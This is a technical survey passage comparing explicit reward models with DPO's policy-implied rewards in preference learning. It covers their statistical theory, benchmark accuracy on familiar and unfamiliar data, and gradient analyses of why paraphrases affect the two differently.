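This has the Bradley-Terry form, with a log-ratio of two language models as the score, much like the policy-implied reward. Here, though, each model is fitted to its own responses by ordinary likelihood. DPO instead freezes the denominator and trains the numerator on the choices.

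The independence assumption is false for Bradley-Terry data. The following example illustrates this but is not a published result. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 0 and −2. A developer draws two responses independently, allowing repeats, and a judge chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, the two distributions are as follows.

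| Response | True reward | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 52.5% | 14.2% | 1.31 |
| B | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| C | −2 | 14.2% | 52.5% | −1.31 |

If the preferred and rejected responses were independent, the preferred response would be A 52.5% of the time, whatever the rejected response was. But when the rejected response is A, the preferred response is also A 78% of the time, because A rarely loses to anything except another copy of itself. The two responses are dependent whenever rewards differ. If the developer draws responses from $\mu$, the probability that $u$ is preferred and $v$ rejected is $2\mu(u)\mu(v)\,\sigma(r(u)-r(v))$, which factors into a function of $u$ times a function of $v$ only if all the rewards are equal.

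The false assumption distorts the probabilities. The classifier predicts that A beats C 93% of the time, and the true figure is 98%. Naive Bayes was overconfident when it counted a cue twice, whereas this classifier is underconfident. The ranking is still right, though, and not by luck. Let $W(y)$ be the chance that $y$ wins against an opponent drawn from $\mu$. Then $p^+ = 2\mu W$ and $p^- = 2\mu(1-W)$, so $\mu$ cancels and

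$$s(y) = \log \frac{W(y)}{1 - W(y)}.$$

A response with a higher reward has a higher chance of beating any given opponent, so $W$ and $s$ both rise with the reward.

This argument requires all responses to be compared with the same pool of opponents. Suppose instead that one response has a reward of 1 and is compared only with opponents that have a reward of 3, while another has a reward of 0 and is compared only with opponents that have a reward of −3. Their scores are −2 and 3, so the worse response ranks higher. Something like this could happen in a dataset that always pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

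The closest published method comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They split each pair into two examples, one labelled as a win and one as a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They argue that this is enough for choosing among responses, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the same response ranked highest. They found the method effective across more than 12,000 training runs.

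With unlimited data and a shared pool of opponents, Sun and colleagues' classifier learns the same $\log(W/(1-W))$ as the generative construction. The classifier models the label given the response, while the generative construction models the response given the label. These two would be a proper pair for the classical comparison of generative and discriminative estimators, unlike an explicit reward model and DPO, which both model the label.

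### Methods that do aim at the preferred distribution

Unlike DPO, some alignment methods train a policy to match $p^+$. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) assumes that the reference policy is a fixed mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$, $\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$. An estimate of $p^+$ then also gives an estimate of $p^-$ and of the ratio between them. The method trains the policy so that its implied ratio matches the ratio in the data. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that with enough data the policy converges to $p^+$, whether or not the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

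In the three-response example, where $t = 1/2$ holds exactly, the ideal version of their method would produce A, B and C with probabilities of 52.5%, 33.3% and 14.2%. DPO with $\beta = 1$ would produce them with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would almost always produce A. So DPO's target can be very different from the distribution of responses that judges preferred.

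Even Higuchi and Suzuki estimate their distribution through classification. In practice, they use the logistic regression loss for separating preferred from rejected responses. This loss is also hard to optimize. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, explain that the ratio $p^-/p^+$ can grow without limit where a response is common among the rejected and almost absent among the preferred. Higuchi and Suzuki transform the loss to reduce the resulting gradient spikes, but the convergence guarantee doesn't cover the transformed loss.

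Takahashi and colleagues instead use $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which cannot exceed $1/t$. They model it as $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whose logarithm is the policy-implied reward with $\beta = 1$. In the example, their method would give the three responses log-ratios of 0.45, 0 and −0.86, while DPO's log-ratios would differ from one another by the full 2 and 4 points of true reward. The same formula can therefore estimate either quantity, depending on the loss.

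### A generative model trained discriminatively

Statisticians call fitting a generative model's parameters by the conditional likelihood of the label discriminative training. This term describes DPO better than either of the classical types does. The DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ follows from the Bayes'-rule classifier above if we assume that preferred responses come from $\pi_\theta$ and rejected ones from the reference policy, and then train $\pi_\theta$ to predict the choices.

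The generative counterpart of DPO is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. It would train the same classifier by fitting $\pi_\theta$ to those responses by maximum likelihood, with the log-ratio to the reference policy as the score. A direct test of the two regimes in preference learning would compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning at different sample sizes. Comparing DPO with an explicit reward model changes the scoring function but not the type of likelihood.

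Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, objected to the name. A probabilistic model has only one likelihood, he argued, so maximizing a different one amounts to changing the model. Let $c$ be the label and $z$ the input. The original model uses one set of parameters $\theta$ for everything. Discriminative training is ordinary maximum likelihood for a larger model with two sets,

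$$q(z, c \mid \theta, \theta') = p(c \mid z, \theta)\; p(z \mid \theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ describes the inputs and $\theta$ only has to predict the label. Dropping the requirement that $\theta = \theta'$ makes the model more flexible, which lowers its bias but leaves the parameters more uncertain. This is the same trade-off as between logistic regression and naive Bayes, now within a single family of models. For DPO, $\theta'$ would describe the distribution of response pairs, and nobody needs to fit it, because the two parts of the likelihood separate.

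The extra flexibility helps only if the original assumptions are wrong. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) point out in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds* that if the data came from the generative model, relaxing it could only make predictions worse. The assumptions are clearly wrong for preference data, because the two responses are not independent given the choice and rejected responses are not typical samples from the reference policy. This is a reason to expect discriminative training to be worthwhile here, at least with plenty of data.

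Generative and discriminative estimation can be combined. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that with few labelled examples the best classifier lay between the two extremes. They used a prior that pulls the parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ towards each other. The model is generative when the prior forces them to be equal and discriminative when it treats them as independent.

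Bishop and Lasserre illustrate this with two classes whose points form elongated clouds, which they wrongly model as round. Each class had 200 training points, only two of them labelled. The purely generative fit put the boundary at right angles to the correct one because it was fitted to the shape of the clouds. The purely discriminative fit did not use the 396 unlabelled points. Settings between these two extremes performed best.

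Some preference training methods also combine generative and discriminative learning. Dumoulin and colleagues describe RRHF, which adds the ordinary likelihood of the preferred response to a ranking loss. In *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003) instead fitted most parameters generatively and a small set discriminatively. An explicit reward model would have this structure if only its linear head were trained on comparisons, since the rest of the network learned from predicting text. Usually, though, the comparisons adjust the whole network, as they do in DPO. The explicit and policy-implied rewards thus both start from the same generatively trained model and then learn discriminatively, so their shared starting point can't by itself explain why they differ.

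### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF and direct training reach the same policy under idealized conditions. The most important condition is that the explicit reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions.

Their simplest version leaves out the reference policy, sets $\beta = 1$ and rewards the policy for entropy, meaning for spreading its probability over many responses. The policy-implied reward is then just $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The argument has two steps:

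- Both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. If the minimum is unique, they find the same function, so the explicit reward $\hat r$ equals $\log \hat\pi$ for the directly trained policy $\hat\pi$.
- Reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ with an entropy bonus leads to the policy proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Since $e^{\hat r} = \hat\pi$, which already sums to one, the second stage returns the policy that direct training had found.

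A companion theorem shows that two-stage RLHF gives the same policy as DPO when the reference policy is restored. The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the policies that minimize the two losses over all possible policies.

Swamy and colleagues prove another equivalence, which shows how a contrastive loss could become generative. In a variant of SPIN, the preferred response is a human demonstration and the rejected one is a fresh sample from the policy being trained. If the loss is linear instead of logistic, the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The term that pushes down the policy's own samples averages to zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. This cancellation doesn't occur in DPO because DPO uses a fixed set of rejected responses and a logistic loss.

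The theorems rule out a gap between the rewards under ideal conditions, so any gap must arise because at least one of those conditions fails. The function classes may differ, because a real network of limited size may not be able to express the same rankings through a linear head as through token probabilities.

Preference data are also finite and sparse. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ unrelated scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. The reward of a new response therefore depends almost entirely on how the network generalizes from other responses.

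The assumption of a unique minimum is weak because many functions can fit the training pairs equally well and differ everywhere else. Swamy and colleagues remark that their proofs then apply to the whole set of minimizers, but two training runs with the same set may still reach different members of it. (If a flexible network can order every training pair correctly, the logistic loss never reaches a minimum, since larger margins always lower it.) The function a run reaches depends on the bias of training: the starting point, the learning rate, the stopping time, and how changing the parameters for one response affects the rewards of others.

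### Three readings and their predictions

Judged by their losses alone, both rewards are discriminative, so the type of estimator should not produce a gap between them. Differences could still arise from the function class, finite data or the bias of training, but the classical theory would not predict their direction or size. On this reading, we have no reason to expect one reward to do better on small datasets and the other on large ones. Making the function classes and the training more alike should shrink any gap.

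It is also possible that the policy-implied reward acts like a generative estimator even though its loss is discriminative. The reward has to pass through a normalized distribution over text, and this constraint might reduce variance and add some bias, as the independence assumption does for naive Bayes. If so, the policy-implied reward should follow Ng and Jordan's pattern and do better than an explicit reward model with few preference pairs but worse with many. The analogy is loose, because Ng and Jordan's logarithmic rate depended on independence between features, which language models don't assume. Zheng and colleagues also stress that a fair comparison needs two classifiers with the same form of decision boundary, and these two rewards compute their scores differently.

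Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on what the policy has to learn. An explicit reward model only judges finished responses. A policy must choose the next token after every possible beginning, and for a reward $r$ (again with $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus) the optimal policy's preference for a token $a$ after the partial response $y_{<k}$ is

$$Q(x, y_{<k}, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } y_{<k},\, a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

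Even if $r$ is simple, $Q$ can be complicated, because it sums over every way of finishing the response. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every cell. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the explicit reward model should perform better wherever generating a good response is harder than judging one, and the gap should close where the two are equally hard.

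This account also predicts that the gap disappears with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the right choice at every step. The policy-implied reward should then be at its greatest disadvantage when preference pairs are scarce, but that is where a generative estimator should have the advantage.

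## How much accuracy do policy-implied rewards lose on unfamiliar responses?

Lin and colleagues published the first systematic comparison in 2024. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from each of three instruction-tuned language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on three preference datasets, with three random seeds. The datasets were HH-RLHF, in which people judged conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude; Chatbot Arena, in which users compared answers from two chatbots; and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the responses.

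Each reward then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and from five others: the other two training datasets, a chat dataset called Nectar, the question-answering dataset WebGPT, and a collection of summaries. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent. The unfamiliar columns are averages over the five other datasets.

| Base model | Training data | Familiar, explicit | Familiar, implied | Unfamiliar, explicit | Unfamiliar, implied |
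|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
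| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On familiar data, the two rewards were about equally accurate. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, and the averages over the nine rows differed by less than 0.1 points. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the policy-implied reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 points at worst.

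So the gap is consistent but modest. Average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.3% for the explicit models and from 76.7% to 63.5% for the policy-implied rewards, so both lost far more to the shift than the roughly 3 points that separate them on unfamiliar data. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the policy-implied rewards' lead over guessing on that data was about five sixths as large as the explicit models' lead.

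Some of the accuracy loss that both rewards share probably comes from differences between the judges. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, while people labelled the other four datasets, so the standard for a good answer may change along with the text. For instance, after Gemma-2B was trained on Arena, its explicit reward was 54% accurate on HH-RLHF and its implied reward was 52% accurate, both close to chance.

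### Exceptions and controlled shifts

The win rates seem to count the 27 combinations of base model, training set and seed, since 14 out of 27 is 52%. If so, the figure of over 90% is based on accuracy averaged over five datasets, and there are exceptions on individual datasets. Lin and colleagues report results by dataset for Gemma-2B, where the explicit model was ahead in 11 of 15 cases. The policy-implied reward was about a point better when trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar.

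They suggest that the policy-implied reward loses the most accuracy under heavy shifts, and that Arena and Nectar are relatively close because both contain chat. This fits some of the results. With HH-RLHF as the training set, the policy-implied reward was 5 points behind the explicit reward model on both Nectar and Arena. But it was 1 point ahead on the summaries, which look like a larger change from HH-RLHF's conversations than Arena does. The kind of shift may therefore matter as well as its size, and Razin and colleagues later tested this directly.

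Lin and colleagues also ran two experiments with Gemma-2B that each changed only one thing. For a prompt shift, they trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same group of annotators had judged both sets. For a response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 labelled them by the same procedure it had used for the original responses. The policy-implied reward was less accurate in both experiments, and a change of judge can't explain this.

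These results fit poorly with the idea that a policy-implied reward behaves like a generative estimator. In Li and colleagues' shortcut experiments, generative classifiers were more accurate than discriminative ones on unfamiliar inputs in all five benchmarks. Here, the reward computed from a generator's probabilities is less accurate than the explicit reward model.

### The token-wise form and the reference policy

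Unlike an explicit reward, a DPO reward adds up a score for every token and measures each score against a reference policy. To separate these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third reward, the plain log-probability $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which adds up token scores as DPO's does but has no reference policy. They trained all three rewards on the same human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. The base models came from Pythia, a family of small open models.

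On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model did best, the plain log-probability came second and the DPO reward came last. Swamy and colleagues measured this mainly by validation likelihood, which is the probability that a reward assigns to the judges' actual choices. Both the token-wise form and the reference policy thus seem to make the reward worse. (The second step is not perfectly clean. A DPO reward is zero for every response when training begins, while the log-probability starts out favouring short and common text, so removing the reference policy also changes the starting point.)

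They then used the rewards for best-of-N sampling, with summaries drawn from either the supervised model or a DPO policy. As N increased, the order of the chosen summaries' win rates came to match the order of the validation likelihoods. Filtering a DPO policy's samples with the policy's own reward raised the win rate, but an explicit model was still significantly better at ranking those samples.

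If this pattern held everywhere, the policy-implied reward would do worse on unfamiliar responses simply because it had learned the familiar ones less well. Swamy and colleagues note that better margins on familiar data often go with better accuracy on unfamiliar data. They add that this doesn't explain why the rewards differ on familiar data in the first place.

In Lin and colleagues' results with Gemma-7B and HH-RLHF, the policy-implied reward was 3.6 points ahead on familiar pairs but 2 points behind on unfamiliar ones, so a worse fit to the training distribution can't explain that deficit. Best-of-N on the training task is also a fairly mild shift compared with a different dataset, so the two studies may be measuring partly different problems.

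### Testing against known preferences

A human label records which response won, but not how close the decision was. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, therefore replaced the human judge with a reward model built on Mistral-7B. They used it to relabel HH-RLHF pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they knew the true probability of every choice. They then trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on about 4,700 prompts, starting both from the same supervised Pythia checkpoints with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

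The explicit model predicted probabilities closer to the true ones on the validation data. It was also better at picking the best and worst responses to test prompts from sets of 2 to 16 newly generated candidates, at every set size.

The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because the training settings differed. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size across experiments, but their appendix lists a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the explicit model and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. Both models trained for a single pass over 4,700 prompts in batches of 64, so DPO made only about 73 small updates and may have been undertrained.

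The section that describes the comparison also leaves $\beta$ out of the formula for the policy-implied probability, which matters a lot for calibration. In the pair worked through earlier, the difference in rewards was 0.7, which gives a preference probability of 0.67. Without $\beta = 0.1$, the difference would be 7 and the probability 0.999. Later formulas in the paper include $\beta$, so the omission may be only a misprint, and it could not have affected the choice of best and worst responses.

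In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues did use the same learning rate for both rewards, $10^{-5}$, over three passes. They assigned the training labels at random, so that there was nothing real to learn, and kept the original labels for validation. The DPO policy memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and its validation loss rose. The explicit model's loss stayed near chance on both sets for every $\beta$ they tried.

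They conclude that the policy-implied reward belongs to a richer class of functions, partly because the output layer of Pythia-1.4B has about 103 million parameters, while a reward head has about 2,000. The parameter count is not very convincing, since training an explicit reward model normally adjusts the whole network, which should have enough capacity to memorize the labels. It seems more likely that the explicit model fits noise more slowly at these settings. Either way, a reward that fits random labels this easily could also fit accidental features of real preference data, which would make it less accurate on new responses.

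### A benchmark where the policy-implied reward wins

The clearest contrary result comes from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well rewards detect small errors. Most test sets pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward can do well by giving higher scores to the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, a single model typically writes both answers, one of which contains a mistake. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one, which shows whether a reward scores a well-presented error above a plain correct answer.

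Liu and colleagues used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, whose developers had trained both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on each of several preference datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Explicit | Policy-implied | Policy-implied, scored without the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
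| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The policy-implied reward was ahead by 2 to 5 points on all four datasets. Lin and colleagues found an average gap of about the same size in the other direction.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference policy is responsible for the advantage, because accuracy falls sharply without it. This seems to contradict Swamy and colleagues, whose token-wise reward did better without a reference policy. The difference is in when the reference policy was removed. Swamy and colleagues left it out of training altogether. Liu and colleagues took policies that had trained with a reference policy and dropped it only when scoring, which amounts to ranking responses by

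$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{r_{\text{implied}}(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The second term has nothing to do with the preferences. It mostly favours short and predictable responses, and it can easily outweigh the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.7 in implied reward adds 7 to the left-hand side, and one extra sentence can lower a response's log-probability by more than that. *RewardBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety, reports the same kind of drop in accuracy for ten DPO models. These drops show that a DPO reward needs its reference policy when scoring, but they don't explain why it beat the explicit model.

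The type of test may be part of the explanation. Two of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics and code, which are a change of subject for models trained mostly on chat. Lin and colleagues saw something similar on RewardBench with Gemma-2B models trained on Arena. The policy-implied reward beat the explicit model by 60.1% to 56.3%, and its largest lead was on reasoning, at 74% to 62%. But after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model won by 7 and 6 points overall, respectively, and it led on reasoning too. So a change of subject doesn't reliably favour the policy-implied reward, and the two studies got opposite results for HH-RLHF.

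RM-Bench also differs from the other comparisons in using the largest matched models. Lin and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that the gap shrinks with scale. On unfamiliar data, the gap averaged 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Gemma-7B.

### Why studies disagree about familiar data

Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data, while the two studies of Pythia models found the explicit model was better. Much of the disagreement could come from how well each group tuned DPO. When Lin and colleagues varied the settings for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model's accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% and DPO's from 78.1% to 80.5%. DPO was worst after one pass with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.03$, and best after a second pass with the same settings. The extra pass raised its accuracy by 2.4 points,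 almost as much as the average gap on unfamiliar data.

Zhang and colleagues made one pass over a far smaller dataset at the same low learning rate. Undertraining is less likely to explain Swamy and colleagues' result, because they report spending a lot of time tuning DPO and reaching much higher scores than earlier work.

The result also depends on the dataset. In Lin and colleagues' table, the explicit model is on average 1.7 points better on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, while the policy-implied reward is 1.2 points better on Arena and 0.7 on HH-RLHF. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on UltraFeedback alone and reused them for the other datasets, so some of these differences may reflect settings that happened to suit one reward better. Random variation is also large. For Gemma-7B on Arena, the standard deviation across seeds was more than 3 points for both rewards.

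Model size may contribute. For Gemma-2B, which is close in size to the Pythia models, the explicit model was at least as accurate as the policy-implied reward on familiar data with all three training sets. For the two 7B models, the policy-implied reward was more accurate in four of six cases.

The studies also measured different things. Unlike ranking accuracy, validation likelihood depends on the size of the reward margins, so two rewards can rank every pair identically and still have different likelihoods if one has larger margins on the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

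### What leaderboards can and cannot show

Public leaderboards cover many more models than the controlled studies, but the models they compare differ in base model, preference data and training settings as well as in type of reward.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, show how much the base model and training data affect a reward model's accuracy. Their benchmark tests whether a reward scores the right response above three others, mostly for prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They also trained explicit reward models, varying the base model, the data and the number of passes over the data. Preference data from the Skywork project helped most with safety and staying on topic, while data from the Tulu project helped most with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average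 for every base model. In mathematics, the base model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 beat models ten times larger built on Llama.

These choices can change accuracy by much more than the average gap between reward types. Two of the Skywork project's explicit reward models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, score 73.1% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. The main change in the newer one was better preference data. That 11-point difference is more than three times the 3-point average gap that Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar data.

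The top entries on RewardBench 2 are explicit reward models and language models acting as judges, with no DPO policy among them. This is weak evidence against policy-implied rewards, because all the models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves were explicit, and developers who want a good scorer usually train a scoring model. The original leaderboard initially favoured recent DPO methods, according to *RewardBench*, except on the Prior Sets, which consist of older preference test sets. In 2025, though, Swamy and colleagues cited the top of that leaderboard as a sign that explicit models generalize better.

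RM-Bench shows that a leaderboard ranking can mislead. Its top scorer is an explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, at 70.1%, while a 13B DPO policy from the Tulu 2 series scores 63.8%. But in every comparison where the two kinds of model were trained on the same data, the DPO rewards were more accurate.

Leaderboard accuracy matters for some uses, such as best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2. So if a policy-implied reward really is several points less accurate, it will probably also pick worse responses in best-of-N sampling.

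*RMGAP*, from May 2026, is partway between a leaderboard and a controlled comparison. Each task has four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. It also has four prompts, each written so that a different response fits best. A reward therefore can't do well by always favoring one style. The 24 entries include an explicit reward model and a DPO policy that share an 8B base from the Tulu 3 series.

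The explicit model was right on 62.7% of pairs and the DPO policy on 55.4%. When choosing the best of four, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. On both measures, the DPO policy beat guessing by less than half as much as the explicit model did. The gap is much larger than Lin and colleagues' average, and the explicit model led in all four domains, including by 5 points in reasoning and 9 in safety. However, these are released models that were not trained side by side, so differences in their training recipes may explain some of the gap. Explicit reward models as a group ranged from 50% to 70% on pairs.

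RMGAP also rewords each prompt twice and checks whether the ranking of the four responses stays the same. The DPO policy kept the same ranking 58.8% of the time, and only two of the other 23 entries were more consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reward that always preferred the longest response would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. The test also rewords only the prompt. Rewording the responses would test a policy-implied reward more directly, because that reward depends on the particular tokens in the response.

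## Why does a change of wording hurt policy-implied rewards more than a change of subject?

How well a reward ranks unfamiliar responses depends on how training on one pair changes the rewards of other responses. Razin and colleagues derive this change for a single training step. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on how similar the responses' hidden representations are. For a policy-implied reward, it also depends on whether the responses use the same tokens.

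### How one training step changes other rewards

Suppose a model trains on the pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$, and $\bar y$ is some other response, to a prompt $\bar x$. A gradient step with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the reward of $\bar y$ by approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \big\langle \nabla r(\bar x, \bar y),\; \nabla r(x, y^+) - \nabla r(x, y^-) \big\rangle, \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big).$$

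The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. This formula applies to both kinds of reward, so any difference must come from the gradients.

Razin and colleagues simplify the gradients by assuming that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit reward model, the last layer is the vector $u$. The gradient of $\langle u, h \rangle$ with respect to $u$ is just $h$, so

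$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle.$$

The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. The wording of $\bar y$ affects this change only through the representation. Since representations from a pre-trained model encode much of a text's meaning, the reward of a paraphrase should usually rise or fall with that of the original.

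For a policy-implied reward, the last layer is the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Write $e_v$ for the vector with a 1 in the position of token $v$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of one token's log-probability is $(e_v - \pi)\,h^\top$, where $\pi$ is the vector of next-token probabilities and $h$ represents the text before that token. Adding this up over both responses gives

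$$\Delta r_{\text{implied}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+) \langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}}, h_{x, y^+_{<l}} \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-) \langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}}, h_{x, y^-_{<l}} \rangle \Big].$$

Similarity between representations still appears, but now a coefficient multiplies it for every pair of tokens. If $y$ is either training response, the coefficient for its token $l$ and token $k$ of $\bar y$ is

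$$\rho_{k,l}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\, \pi(v \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

When the two tokens match, $\rho$ cannot be negative, and similar contexts raise the reward as they do for an explicit model. When the tokens differ, the first term is zero and $\rho$ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been probable in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase, and training against a rejected response can raise the reward of its paraphrase.

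### One-token answers

In the simplest case, each answer is a single token. Suppose a prompt asks for agreement, and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "nope" 0.1. In the training pair, "yes" is preferred to "no". Suppose also that the explicit reward model represents each answer with two coordinates, one for agreement and one for wording: (1, 1) for "yes", (1, −1) for "sure", (−1, 1) for "no" and (−1, −1) for "nope". The table shows how one training step changes each reward, with arbitrary units in each column.

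| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in policy-implied reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | +0.6 | +2 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | +2 |
| no | 0.1 | −1.4 | −2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.4 | −2 |

The explicit model now prefers "sure" to "nope", although it trained on neither. The policy-implied reward of both words falls by exactly the same amount. The step adds to the row of $U$ for "yes" and subtracts from the row for "no", and it does not touch the other two rows. "Sure" and "nope" still lose probability because the normalizer has grown, but the normalizer is the same for both and cancels in the comparison:

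$$r(x, \text{sure}) - r(x, \text{nope}) = \beta \langle U_{\text{sure}} - U_{\text{nope}}, h_x \rangle - \beta \langle U^{\text{ref}}_{\text{sure}} - U^{\text{ref}}_{\text{nope}}, h_x \rangle = 0.$$

More training doesn't help, since those rows never receive a gradient. Better representations don't help either, because the policy predicts a one-token answer from the prompt's representation $h_x$ without processing the answer itself, whereas the explicit model processes the answer before scoring it.

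Razin and colleagues prove this under four assumptions: the hidden representations are fixed, every response is a single token, both rewards can rank every training pair correctly, and the learning rate is below a stated limit. Both rewards then fit the training set perfectly. The policy-implied reward gives a tie on every pair of tokens that were not responses in training, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 0.5 at every training step.

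Let $u^*$ be the shortest vector for which $\langle u^*, h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle \geq 1$ on every training pair. Gradient descent turns the explicit model's vector $u$ towards the direction of $u^*$, so after enough steps the model is guaranteed to rank correctly every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. If the representations don't separate good answers from bad ones in the same direction for new words, this guarantee may cover few test pairs.

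In the proof, both losses become logistic regressions. The explicit model's features are the difference between two representations, while the policy's are a matrix the size of $U$ that is zero outside the rows of the two response tokens. The theorem therefore shows a large gap between two discriminative estimators that differ only in their features. This supports the view that the gap comes from the function class and the bias of training rather than from the policy-implied reward being generative.

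Fixing the representations rules out one way a policy could generalize. If training could also move $h_x$, a training step that favors "yes" over "no" would push it in the direction $U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}$. The reward of "sure" relative to "nope" would then change in proportion to $\langle U_{\text{sure}} - U_{\text{nope}}, U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}} \rangle$. This inner product is positive if words with similar meanings have similar rows in $U$, as they often do after pre-training. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network adds further terms, and they rely on experiments to show that these terms don't reverse the effect.

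### New prompts with familiar answers

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study almost the same one-token setting and reach a much more favourable result, because they vary the prompts and keep the responses fixed. They follow the reward margin $m_j$, the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, for each pair $j$. Under continuous training it changes at a rate proportional to

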